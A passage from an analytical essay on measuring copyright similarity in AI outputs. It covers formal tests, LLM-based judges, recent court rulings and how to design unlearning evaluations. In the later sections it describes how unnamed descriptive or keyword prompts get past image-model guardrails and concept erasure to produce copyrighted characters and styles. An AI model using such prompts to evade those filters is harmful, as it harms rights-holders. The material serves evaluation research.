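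Elkin-Koren and colleagues show that a developer can't allow parodies of Orbison's song just by choosing a safe model that has learned it. The final model has to stay close to the safe models for all protected works, including unrelated ones. If the safe model for another song never learned Orbison's, it gives the parody a tiny probability, and the final model must do nearly the same.

The test is too lenient when protected expression reaches the model indirectly. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith allowed Andy Warhol to use her portrait of the singer Prince as a reference for one illustration, and Warhol made 16 works from it. A model trained on Warhol's pictures but not on Goldsmith's photograph could still reproduce her expression, and the test would wrongly classify that model as safe.

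Vyas and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested grouping works with shared content so the developer can leave them out together. If a work's content appears in at most m training items, splitting the data into m + 1 parts ensures that at least one part lacks it. But the developer has to make a legal judgement about which items in an enormous training set share protected expression.

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, seeks conditions sufficient to prevent infringement. He calls the idea of reducing copyright to privacy a straw man, since nobody proposes to replace the whole law with a formula. Researchers can later improve conditions that are too strict, but he treats overly lenient ones as failures. This approach suits a developer whose only aim is to avoid infringement. It helps less with unlearning, where losing lawful parodies also counts as a failure.

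Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann raise a further objection in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023). According to Cohen, they point out that someone who copied a work cannot defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness fails as a legal defence, but values it for making similar outputs rare. An evaluator can easily accept this point, because the aim of evaluation is to measure how often copying occurs.

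#### Copying despite the guarantee

Cohen also proves that a model built with the basic procedure can reproduce a training work word for word. His example is a deliberately bad training program that builds a lookup table. When a prompt describes the ideas of a stored book, the model returns the book.

After the data is split, only one half-model has the book in its table. For that prompt, it gives the book a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The other half-model gives the book a tiny probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is therefore zero for every output except the book, so rescaling raises the book's probability to 1. The inequality still holds, but k is so large for this prompt that the inequality offers no protection. For example, a user could get Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by asking for rhyming advice about life.

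Requiring a small k for every prompt does not solve the problem either. Each answer can reveal up to k bits of the training data, so a user who asks enough questions can piece together all of it. Cohen designed these examples to make the method fail, and he accepts that it may work in many natural settings.

Cohen also describes an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, who prompted a protected image model repeatedly and kept the output closest to a chosen work. When they used the work's original caption as the prompt, the infringement rate rose from 0.40% for a single attempt to 13.64% with repeated attempts. Their version of the protection differed from the published one, so the result does not fully settle how effective the published version is.

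Cohen's alternative protects users who do not cause the copying themselves. It uses an imaginary clean room, where the model learned from data without the work or anything derived from it. If a user there would produce something substantially similar to the work with probability at most β, the training method must keep that user's probability of copying with the real model below a limit κ.

Cohen proves that differential privacy, which restricts how much any one training item can affect the model, achieves this if no two training items derive from the same copyrighted work. Leaving out a small correction term, the limit is:

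κ = (e^ε N + 1)β

Here ε measures how much influence one item may have, and N is the number of copyrighted works represented in the data. With ε = 1 and N = 10,000, the multiplier is about 27,000. A user who wants a risk below one in a thousand would need a clean-room risk below about one in 27 million.

Cohen considers suitable data feasible for tens of thousands of items but hopeless for training a large general model from scratch. No one can check a user's β either. But the clean room suggests a useful check for evaluators. If a prompt describes Steinberg's invented façades one by one, a model that never saw his cover might draw them too, so the output would be weak evidence that unlearning failed.

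### The length of a description

Scheffler, Tromer and Varia (2022), in *Formalizing Human Ingenuity*, address the comparison after filtration, which near access-freeness leaves undefined. They measure how much easier it is to produce the accused work with access to the original than without it.

1. The two sides agree on the unprotected background, including facts, ideas and earlier works.
2. The claimant writes a short computer program that produces the accused work from the background and the original.
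3. The defendant writes a short program that produces it from the background alone.
4. The court subtracts the cost of the claimant's program from the cost of the defendant's.

As a formula:

similarity = C(R, y | bg) − C(P, y | bg, x)

The original is x, the accused work is y and the background is bg. P is the claimant's program and R is the defendant's. C is a program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The running-time term penalizes programs that try every possibility.

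In one of their examples, a jeweller claimed that a competitor had copied a jewelled pin shaped like a bee. The defendant's program needs A bits to specify the whole pattern of jewels on the accused pin. The claimant's program can copy the overlapping part, which accounts for O of those bits, from the original pin, so it needs only A − O. The running times are about the same, so the similarity is the difference in program length, O. The court had found little overlap beyond what follows from the idea of a jewelled bee, so O is small, which agrees with the court's finding of no infringement.

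This approach can detect copying even when the appearance has changed. For the night version of Steinberg's cover, the claimant's program could copy the layout and façades and recolour them, while the defendant's would have to specify every building. The claimant's program would be much shorter, even though the colours and mood differ.

The evidence for the measure is weaker than its mathematics. Scheffler and colleagues report that their measure agrees with the courts in all the cases they discuss, including *Feist* and *Altai*. But the courts found no infringement in any of their six main examples, so these cases cannot show that the measure detects it. The researchers also inferred the programs' complexity from the courts' findings instead of writing the programs, so some of the agreement was guaranteed.

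The framework accounts for the difference between ideas and expression through the agreed background, so Elkin-Koren and colleagues are too harsh when they say it overlooks that difference. But the court and the parties still have to do the filtration themselves, and the court has to choose a threshold. The practical version also relies on programs the two sides supply, because no general procedure can compute the shortest possible program. Relying on the court and the parties in this way might work in a lawsuit over one picture, but not in an evaluation of several thousand.

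Vyas and colleagues point out that the measure is closely related to their own, near access-freeness. An output with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10 bits to specify, so we can read its k as the number of bits that access to the original saves in specifying the output. Both methods measure how much was copied, but neither determines how many bits are too many.

### How common an element is

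Other measures could help filter out stock elements. In *Acuff-Rose v. Jostens* (1998), a court let a company copy the phrase "You've Got to Stand for Something" from a song because it had become a cliché. *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal* (Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues, 2024) proposes using generative models to find such elements. Models tend to produce patterns that are common in their training data, so an element that a model readily produces is probably common.

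They covered the apple in René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man* and used an image model to fill the gap. The model produced a man's face, as one would expect if the apple was an unusual choice. They also gave the language model GPT-2 the beginnings of idioms. It assigned "mouth" a probability of 74% after "put words in someone's", but rated "yourself" more likely than "ear" after "play it by".

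Hacohen and colleagues consider these results consistent with copyright law. But the last result shows a weakness, because "play it by ear" is also a stock phrase, and an evaluator who relied on GPT-2 would have treated it as original. A newer model would probably complete the phrase correctly, but could still make the same mistake with less familiar conventions.

Fame causes the opposite error. Pictures of a popular character can be so common in the training data that a model produces them readily, although popularity does not end a copyright. Hacohen and colleagues recommend removing duplicates and pirated copies from the data, which would help but would leave the many different licensed pictures of a famous character. Conversely, an obscure fact or a rarely used technique may be free to copy even though a model is unlikely to produce it.

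Other researchers measure originality on a scale. *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization* (2024) measures how far a picture is from what a model would normally produce for a general description. Mickey Mouse is very unlike the typical result for "a mouse", so he counts as highly original. *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024) represents a picture with learned tokens, which act like new words in the model's vocabulary, and finds that more original pictures need more tokens to reconstruct.

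A scale could help an evaluator decide which works have such thin protection that only a near-identical output infringes. But its results are sensitive to the starting description. Mickey is unusual compared with "a mouse", but much less so compared with "a cartoon mouse with round black ears, white gloves and red shorts". Judge Kaplan identified this problem in *Mannion*.

Hacohen and colleagues present their scores as evidence for people to weigh, not as a way to automate copyright decisions. People drafting a target sheet could use the scores the same way. If a model keeps drawing water towers on New York roofs when the prompt doesn't mention Steinberg, that supports listing water towers as unprotected.

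### Models as judges

CopyJudge attempts every step of *Altai*'s procedure. It uses vision-language models, which can take pictures as input and answer questions about them in words. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in several roles:

1. One model describes the composition, theme, colours and other elements of both pictures.
2. Another removes elements that copyright probably does not protect, such as common patterns, and lists the original ones that remain.
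3. Three models each give a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a reason and a level of confidence. They see one another's answers and may revise their own, for up to five rounds.
4. A final model combines the results, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as infringement.

The scoring models also receive example pairs with human ratings. CopyJudge was right more than 90% of the time on the characters and artworks, and it was much more accurate than SSCD on characters. But each set contains only 60 pictures, and the researchers themselves chose clear examples of both kinds.

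The result on D-Rep is much less impressive, because CopyJudge's 75.7% accuracy is only slightly better than the 73% or so from answering "not infringing" every time. Its accuracy and F1 score together imply that it caught only about half of the pairs people had rated as highly similar.

Liu and colleagues also tested what each part of the system contributed, using 200 D-Rep pairs. A single model without the extra steps was right 73.7% of the time. Adding abstraction and filtration raised accuracy to 76.5%. Adding the human-rated examples instead raised it by the same amount but improved F1 more. The complete system was right 78.5% of the time.

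These small gains are hard to interpret because the human ratings measure similarity, not infringement. People might rate two pictures as very similar because they share an unprotected subject. A judge that correctly ignored the subject would then disagree with those ratings, so better filtration could lower the score on this test.

*Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) introduces PSALM, a more recent system that applies EU law to text. It has ten evaluators for different kinds of similarity and uses GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. The researchers wrote test pairs to represent known levels of similarity, and the judge usually gave the intended score. Most errors were between neighbouring levels. Scores varied more for characters and pastiche, where human experts also disagree.

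PSALM's designers conclude that it is better at detecting very high or very low similarity than at deciding borderline cases. They also say that agreement with pairs they wrote themselves does not establish agreement with a copyright lawyer or a court. Liu and colleagues did not use court decisions as labels for CopyJudge either, so neither result measures agreement with judges or juries. ArtBulb's test against experts' labels came closer to a professional standard, but those labels concerned whether a style is distinctive, not whether one picture infringes another.

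An evaluator can avoid CopyJudge's weakest step by giving the scoring models a human-written target sheet. The models then only have to look for the listed elements, which is a narrower task than deciding what copyright protects. The evaluator should also have the models answer separately for each element, so that a person can check the reasons behind a score.

### Comparing sets of works

*Quantifying Likeness*, by Drouillard, Spencer and colleagues, describes a small model that artists can adapt to check whether AI-generated pictures resemble their work. A 2024 workshop paper with the same main title develops the approach with Mickey Mouse. Unlike the systems above, which compare one picture with another, the method compares a set of "plaintiff" pictures with a set of "defendant" pictures, using a simple classification task to measure similarity. The researchers used pictures from real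 legal disputes to find settings that worked across different examples, then applied the method to AI-generated images and the art of the Ukrainian painter Maria Prymachenko.

The workshop paper presents comparing sets as closer to a realistic legal setting. This is reasonable for Mickey, because courts can look for a character's recurring traits across several works.

Unlike Mickey, the style that runs through Prymachenko's paintings is not a character. A high score might come from features that copyright does not protect in any single painting, as in Maya Hayuk's failed claim against Starbucks. The same classifier could therefore support a legal assessment of Mickey but only a style assessment of Prymachenko. Even for Mickey, the evaluator has to check individual outputs, because comparing sets can miss a single copy.

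### Can a program compute substantial similarity?

Elkin-Koren and colleagues, like Bogen and colleagues, doubt that a program could fully determine substantial similarity. They argue that infringement does not reduce to a yes-or-no computation, because copyright relies on flexible standards. A program would also have no single stable answer to match. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* says nobody can predict how lay juries will react to every variation a model might produce.

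This is a strong argument against treating a score as a verdict. But juries are hard for human evaluators to predict too, so the argument does not show that people would do better than a program at every part of the task. Most researchers who build these tools also do not claim that the tools can deliver a verdict. Scheffler and colleagues want to make one part of a court's work more predictable, and Drouillard and colleagues say their model should not replace legal judgement.

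A more modest claim is that a score can select outputs for people to review. For this, the program only has to score most of the seriously similar outputs higher than the harmless ones, even if it draws the legal line in the wrong place. The results for PSALM and for SSCD on artworks make this plausible, at least for clear cases.

Hacohen and colleagues warn that output filters turn a flexible standard into a rigid rule, which can lead to too much or too little enforcement. Human review reduces over-enforcement because a person can clear a lawful parody that the program flagged. But reviewers never see infringing outputs that score too low to be flagged, and CopyJudge's misses on D-Rep show that this could be a serious problem. A lower cut-off would catch more of these outputs but give reviewers more work. Checking a random sample of low-scoring outputs would help estimate how many infringing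 ones remain.

An evaluator should use more than one tool because the tools fail in different ways. A copy detector can find close reproductions with little computation, while a vision-language model given the target sheet can look for the same character or buildings in a new picture. Reviewers would see anything either tool flagged. This design is reasonable, but the studies above did not test it against lawyers' judgements.

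The developer should not use the same program to guide the edit and evaluate it. Liu and colleagues used CopyJudge's feedback to rewrite prompts that had produced memorized images, and the average infringement score fell from 0.869 to 0.468. But CopyJudge also supplied those scores, so part of the drop may come from copying that it fails to detect. An unlearning method trained to improve its score from a particular program could do so in the same way, even though a lawyer would still recognize the copied picture.

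## Court rulings on AI output as reference cases

An evaluator who sets a cut-off for a similarity score, or trains people to rate outputs, needs examples with known answers. Court rulings on AI output could supply them. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), from the website Chat GPT Is Eating the World, shows 138 copyright suits as of August 29, 2026, but very few of them have led to a ruling that compares an output with a work.

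Most of those few rulings decided a motion to dismiss, which a defendant files before the two sides have gathered evidence. The judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the claim is plausible. If it is, the case continues, and the claimant may still lose. Summary judgment comes later, when a judge decides an issue without a trial because a reasonable jury could reach only one answer from the evidence.

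### Summaries of novels and of news

On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal district court in Manhattan refused to dismiss a large group of authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe the copyrights in their books. He relied on two outputs about George R. R. Martin's fantasy novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). One was a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. The other was an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, according to Saul Ewing's *Class of Authors Can Pursue Copyright Infringement Claims Against OpenAI in SDNY*. Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming* reports that the sequel was only an outline but reused Martin's settings and characters, including Tyrion, Sansa and Daenerys.

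Stein applied the New York "more discerning observer" test, which disregards unprotected elements. He treated plot, characters and setting as protected, and stock characters, stock themes and abstract ideas as unprotected. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025) notes that he would have reached the same result under the ordinary observer test. Copying in fact was not an obstacle, because the plaintiffs had alleged that OpenAI had access to their books and that the outputs were based on them.

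Judge Stein decided only that a reasonable jury could find the two outputs substantially similar to Martin's work. He did not rule on the authors' other examples, which he called "by and large, significantly less detailed" (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim*). He also left fair use for later.

Six months earlier, in *New York Times v. Microsoft*, Stein had ruled the other way, also on a motion to dismiss, holding that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI's motion to dismiss claims* (2025) covers that opinion. OpenAI argued that the book summaries were no different, but Stein disagreed. Loeb & Loeb's *In Re OpenAI Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* explains that he thought the news summaries had only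 restated unprotected elements, and that they differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

The unprotected elements probably matter more than the differences in wording, since a summary of *A Game of Thrones* is also much shorter than the novel and uses different sentences. Anyone may repeat a newspaper's report that a council voted to close a library, because the reporter did not create the vote. Martin did invent Ned Stark's execution. Once a court sets the facts aside, little remains of a typical news summary, while a detailed summary of a novel still contains a long sequence of invented events.

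Stein also wrote that the book summary "conveys the overall tone and feel of the original work". Tone and feel are less useful criteria for an evaluator, since a plain summary can copy a plot closely without sounding like the novel. Checking for particular characters and events would be easier to repeat.

The two rulings leave a wide range of summaries between them unsettled. A sentence saying that noble families fight over a throne takes only an idea, while the detailed summary may take too much. Stein did not say how many incidents a summary can include before it takes too much, and the less detailed outputs he passed over would have been the best evidence of where that limit lies.

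A news summary may also infringe copyright. When major publishers sued the AI company Cohere, the court let them proceed with a claim over "substitutive summaries", which the publishers said readers could use in place of the articles. Naraghi reports in *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims* that the court accepted that facts are free to use but said their original presentation may be protected. The publishers' allegation that the outputs closely followed the articles' phrasing, structure and stylistic choices was enough at that stage. The court also declined to adopt a rigid numerical threshold. An evaluator should therefore label a news summary by what it repeats from the article, not by its subject.

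### Film characters

On May 22, 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr., of the federal district court in Los Angeles, let Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. proceed with their lawsuit against the Chinese company MiniMax. Its service Hailuo AI generates images and short videos from text prompts. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) describes the outputs at issue as "near perfect likenesses" of the studios' characters. *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the judge included one of these outputs in his order, a picture of the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO.

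MiniMax argued that the studios had not plausibly alleged valid copyrights in the characters apart from the films. The judge relied on *DC Comics v. Towle*, the Batmobile case, and found that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for protection. He also held that sample pictures the studios' lawyers had generated plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted." The studios alleged that these pictures often contained costumes, accessories and background details that were not in the prompt.

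This ruling supports comparing outputs with a character's recurring traits, without matching each output to a particular film frame. But it only establishes that the claim is plausible, and the lawyers had an incentive to pick convincing samples. It does not help decide whether a picture of a squat robot with R2-D2's domed head but different colours and markings copies the character.

*Disney v. Midjourney* could supply harder examples. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company in June 2025, and Warner Bros. filed a similar suit that September. Midjourney replied to the first suit that it does not reproduce its training pictures but creates new ones from patterns it has learned. Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) suggests that the studios will probably have to argue similarity for each output separately. If so, one court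 could label many pictures under the same test, which would be much more useful than isolated rulings from different courts.

By the summer of 2026, the case had not reached that point. Midjourney asked in July for judgment on whether an online service is liable when its users infringe copyright, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). If Midjourney won on that issue, the court could decide some claims without comparing a picture with a character. The law firm McKool Smith listed an August deadline for mediation and a November 9 deadline for expert evidence, so a ruling on similarity before 2027 seemed unlikely.

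### Artists and book covers

*Andersen v. Stability AI* is the oldest copyright infringement suit against generative AI companies and the one most closely connected with artists' complaints about style. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. They initially claimed that every output of a model trained on infringing images automatically infringes, though they admitted that outputs are usually not a "close match" to any training image. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* explains that Judge William Orrick rejected this argument because infringement traditionally requires substantial similarity.

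In August 2024, Orrick let the artists proceed with claims about the model itself, including whether it is an infringing copy. Those claims are separate from the question of whether its outputs are too similar to the artists' work, and he expected to return to them at summary judgment. The hearing is now set for February 17, 2027, after Andersen requested a postponement, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). The court in *Andersen* has confirmed that the similarity requirement applies to image models, but it has not yet decided whether a particular output is too close to an artist's picture.

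A smaller case has come closer to testing a style. Robert Santora, a freelance artist who designed covers for the romance and thriller writer Sandra Brown, claimed that her publisher, Hachette, later used AI to make covers that copied his. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* reports that he objected to the shared "look and feel", including Brown's name in a large sans-serif font and a cleaner, more unified appearance, and said that the covers also copied specific artistic elements. The firm points out that romance covers commonly share dramatic lighting, striking couples, flowing fabrics and bold lettering.

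In July 2026, a New York federal judge dismissed Santora's claims because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. Law360's headline, *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, suggests the dispute may not be over. The result fits the older cases, since a court can easily filter out a large font and a tidy layout. But a claim can fail at this stage because the artist described the copying badly, even if the pictures are similar. An evaluator should check the judge's reasons and look at the covers before using them as examples of lawful resemblance.

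Developers sometimes restrict style imitation without a court ruling. Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026), a digest of copyright news, reports that ChatGPT began blocking direct requests to copy an author's style in July 2026, and suggests that OpenAI may foresee liability for outputs. That suggestion is a guess about the company's motives and does not show that imitating a style is infringement.

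### Rulings that leave similarity undecided

A lawsuit comparing an AI image with a film still can survive a motion to dismiss without a ruling that labels the image as infringing or not. In October 2024, Elon Musk showed an AI-generated image for 11 seconds at a Tesla event. Alcon Entertainment, which owns the film *Blade Runner 2049*, alleged that the image copied a well-known still and that Tesla or Musk had made it by feeding the film's images into an AI generator. Musk replied that the 12 shared elements Alcon listed, such as a post-apocalyptic setting, were only general ideas.

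Judge George Wu let the case continue in February 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) explains that he found it plausible that the defendants had copied the still as an input, partly because of "general similarities" between the pictures. But Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla* (2026) reports that he did not decide whether the final image was substantially similar, so it would be a mistake to record the claimant's success as a positive example of substantial similarity.

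The Ninth Circuit's decision of September 16, 2026 on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could lead to the opposite mistake. Programmers alleged that Copilot produced code similar to theirs without the authors' names and copyright notices. They relied on section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits intentionally removing such information. The court rejected their claim, as Mullin (2026) reports in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*. According to Fenwick's *Nothing to Remove*, the court held that Copilot creates new code and does not make copies with this information removed.

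The decision therefore makes it harder to treat a missing notice as a violation when the system has written new code. That code can still infringe if it takes too much of an earlier program's protected structure, which was the issue in *Altai*.

### Decisions from Germany and China

Courts outside the United States have decided liability, not just whether a claim is plausible. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* (2025) reports that on November 11, 2025, a Munich court held OpenAI liable to GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, in a dispute over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. This ruling gives an evaluator a firmer answer than the American ones, but a recited lyric is one of the easiest outputs to judge.

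Another German ruling, reported in July 2026, went against the music generator Suno. Copyhype cites first-hand accounts that the court treated outputs that could be retrieved in Germany as possible infringements there. The written judgment was not public, and Suno could appeal, so an evaluator could not yet tell which musical similarities mattered.

A Chinese company's website let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held that these pictures infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the original artwork. It also ordered the company to ensure that ordinary prompts about Ultraman could not produce pictures substantially similar to that artwork. The court thus used a legal test of copying to define successful suppression, though only for one well-known character and under Chinese law.

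### Using the rulings as labels

An evaluator could use these rulings as data by pairing each output with the work it was compared with and labeling each pair. The label would be "yes" if the court found infringement, "no" if it found too little similarity, and "open" if it left the question for later. The table applies these labels to the rulings that addressed particular outputs.

| Output and comparison work | Test | Stage | Decision on similarity | Label |
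|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's summary and sequel outline; Martin's novels | More discerning observer | Motion to dismiss | A reasonable jury could find it | Open |
| ChatGPT's summaries; news articles | Substantial similarity, with facts set aside | Motion to dismiss | Not similar enough | No |
| Cohere's summaries; news articles | Plausible substantial similarity | Motion to dismiss | Plausible | Open |
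| Hailuo's images; film characters | *Towle* for protection, then plausible infringement | Motion to dismiss | Plausible | Open |
| Hachette's covers; Santora's art | Substantial similarity | Dismissal, possibly temporary | Not shown | Provisional no |
| Musk's image; film still | None applied to the final image | Motion to dismiss | Not decided | Open |
| Website's images; Ultraman artwork | Chinese law on reproduction and adaptation | Judgment on liability | Infringing | Yes, in China |

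None of the American rulings in the table is labelled "yes". An open label cannot show that a rater is wrong, because a jury could decide either way. In *Sedlik*, the trial judge left the Miles Davis tattoo to the jury, which found no substantial similarity. A program that never flagged anything would therefore match both American "no" labels, and none of these rulings would show that it was wrong.

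The available labels can still show that a program flags too much. A program that scores a summary as infringing just because it repeats the facts in a news article conflicts with Stein's ruling. The evaluator could also check whether the program sends the Martin summary and the R2-D2 picture to a human reviewer, as a cautious program should, since the judges considered those claims strong enough to continue. This would test whether the program is useful for screening, but not whether it can predict verdicts.

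Lawsuits are a poor sample of ordinary outputs. Claimants tend to sue over valuable works and choose their most striking examples, while an edited model may produce faint or partial resemblances to a little-known illustration. Suppose a program gave the R2-D2 picture a score of 0.95 and a news summary 0.20. Any cut-off between the two would be consistent with the rulings, but cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.9 would give opposite results for every output scoring between them. The two scores are also hard to compare because one output is a picture and the other is text.

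A language model used as the judge may have learned about Stein's ruling during training and could repeat the outcome without comparing the texts. Changing the characters' names would make this less likely, though the model could still recognise a famous plot. Rulings issued after the model's training ended are safer test cases.

Disputes between human authors can fill some of the gaps. *Steinberg* is a firm "yes", because the judge found copying without leaving the issue to a jury. One recent firm "no" is the *Wolff judgment* (2026), in which a New York court granted summary judgment against the novelist Lynne Freeman, who had accused another author of copying her unpublished romantic fantasy novel. According to Mealey's, in *Judge* (2026), the similarities consisted of unprotected tropes. Raters can learn from such a decision to ignore the conventions of a genre. It can also be used to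 test whether software ignores them, and the test doesn't depend on how the later book was written.

The value of the collection varies with the target:

- For plots, the Martin and Freeman rulings give useful guidance on invented events and genre conventions, but they do not fix the amount of detail that is too much.
- For news, Stein's earlier ruling and the Cohere case help separate facts from their presentation. They are less useful for literary nonfiction, where the two are harder to tell apart.
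- For famous characters, the MiniMax and Ultraman rulings can check whether a program recognises clear likenesses. Neither settles how many traits a generic lookalike may share.
- For individual pictures, older cases such as *Steinberg* are better references than the AI rulings, especially when an output keeps a composition but changes its mood.
- For style alone, the rulings cannot set a cut-off. The Hachette dismissal is at most a provisional example of a shared look that did not infringe, and there is no matching example of a style that did.

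## Choosing prompts, samples, judges and pass marks

With so few court rulings to use as labels, an evaluator has to design a test that reaches its own verdicts. Imagine that a living illustrator complains about an image model, and the developer edits the model to suppress her work. She names 30 illustrations that she thinks it copies. The test could run as follows:

1. Fix the comparison works. The evaluator lists the 30 illustrations and completes a target sheet for each one before seeing any outputs.
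2. Choose the prompts, including some that never mention the illustrator.
3. Generate many images from each prompt, using the settings that ordinary users have.
4. Screen the images. Software compares each one with all 30 works and flags the closest pairs.
5. Show the flagged pairs to a panel of people.
6. Apply a pass mark chosen before the test began.

The result applies only to the listed works. If the illustrator has published 300 pictures, a clean result for 30 of them is weak evidence about the other 270.

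### Why an average is not enough

A court compares one output with one work, so a single picture can be enough to infringe, but researchers usually report an average over many pictures. For example, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* generates 100 images for each erased style and averages their CLIP scores, which measure how well each image fits its prompt. A lower average counts as better erasure, and the calculation doesn't include any of the artist's paintings.

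Averaging the similarity to real works would still be misleading. Say software scores 2,000 images from each of two edited models, from 0 to 1, for their similarity to the nearest of the 30 illustrations. Every image from the first model scores 0.30. The second model produces 1,999 images that score 0.20 and one near-copy that scores 0.98. The second model's average is lower, and so better, at about 0.20, but only that model produced a picture the illustrator could plausibly sue over.

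The evaluator should therefore report, for each work, how many images are too similar to it. If 20 of the 2,000 images infringe and all 20 copy the same illustration, the overall rate is 1%, but the edit has failed for that illustration and may have succeeded for the other 29 works.

### Prompts with and without a name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether image models draw copyrighted characters when users don't name them. It covered 50 characters, including Mario, Batman and Elsa, and ran most of its tests on the open model Playground v2.5. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that could interpret images, judged whether each picture showed a recognisable character.

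Prompts with the character's name produced about 60% of the characters, and descriptions of about 60 words without the name still produced about 48%. The wording of the descriptions also made a large difference. The researchers generated 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by how close the model's text encoder placed them to the name. The top-ranked descriptions produced about half of the characters and the bottom-ranked ones about a third.

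Short prompts could work nearly as well. Prompts of five keywords that often appeared with a character's name in the captions of LAION, a huge collection of web images, produced about 20 of the 50 characters. The prompt "videogame, plumber" was enough to produce Mario.

Misspelling the names had the opposite effect. The model drew only 8 of the 50 characters when the researchers changed one letter at random, and only 1 when they changed three letters. Nobody had edited this model to forget anything, but an evaluator who tested it only with misspelled names would have concluded that it could hardly draw the characters.

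He and colleagues also tried to block the characters without changing the model's weights. When a language model rewrote each named request as a more generic description, the number of characters generated fell from about 30 out of 50 to 14. Adding a negative prompt, which steers the image away from listed words such as the character's name and typical features, reduced it to about 4, or 8% of the 50.

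More recent systems have the same weakness. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, March 2026) tested 14 image models on 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and company logos. Prompts that described the subject without naming it produced a recognisable result 27–28% of the time on average. Three of the systems refused about 80% of the prompts that named the subject, but across all 14 models, only 7–8% of the prompts that didn't name it were refused. A test that used only names would therefore have mostly measured those three systems' filters.

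These rates don't apply to a little-known illustrator, because more popular subjects appeared 1.7 times as often as less popular ones. Celebrities and logos also raise questions about publicity rights and trademark more than copyright.

Concept erasure can fail in the same way. Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, tested 11 erasure methods on four artists' styles. When the prompt named the artist, the methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1. When the prompt only implied the style, they scored between 0.18 and 0.58. One such prompt, for Van Gogh, described a lone oak under a swirling, starry night.

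The gap probably exaggerates how often the styles came back. Both scores are zero if the software still detects the style. Otherwise, the first compares captions and the second compares images, so the two scales differ. Fuchi and Takagi also selected implicit prompts that had triggered the style in the original model. Even so, a test that always names the artist would miss this problem.

For the illustrator, the evaluator could divide 40 prompts into four groups of ten:

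- prompts with her name;
- titles of her works, without her name;
- descriptions of her pictures, without names or titles;
- ordinary requests for the subjects she draws, taken from real users if possible.

The descriptions should use only entries from the unprotected column of the target sheet, so that the prompt can't be the source of any protected elements in the output. If a prompt asks only for "a treehouse at night" and the output includes her rope bridge, crooked chimney and round red door, the model supplied them.

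The evaluator should report the groups separately, because easy prompts can lower the overall infringement rate and hide a failure. If 5 of the 500 images made with her name infringed, the rate would be 1%. Adding 1,500 clean images from the other groups would reduce it to 0.25%, although the model would be just as likely to infringe when someone uses her name. The developer should not see the prompts before the test, because it could tune the edit to those exact words.

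### The attempts behind the examples

A dispute in *Disney v. Midjourney* shows why the evaluator also has to record every attempt that produced nothing of interest. The studios' complaints contain striking pictures of their characters, which Midjourney's image generator made from the studios' prompts. The studios agreed to disclose those prompts and the outputs that appeared alongside the pictures. Midjourney also wanted the other prompts the studios tried and their results.

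On June 15, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin refused to make the studios disclose their unused prompts and outputs. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (Tushnet, 2026) explains that he treated them as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, which the other side can rarely obtain. Midjourney objected that the studios could pass off their own engineered images as typical of what its users make. Richlin thought the unused prompts were a negligible part of a case involving tens of millions of subscribers' prompts, which the two sides planned to sample. He added that Midjourney was free to investigate the prompts the studios had submitted to its service.

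The infringement rate can't be calculated because the number of attempts is missing. Suppose a complaint shows 20 infringing pictures. If the lawyers needed 25 attempts to get them, the rate was 80%. If they needed 20,000, it was 0.1%. A court could find that each of the 20 pictures infringes in either case, but an evaluator who doesn't know the number of attempts can't tell whether the model copies often or rarely. Tushnet criticises the ruling for making it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing output.

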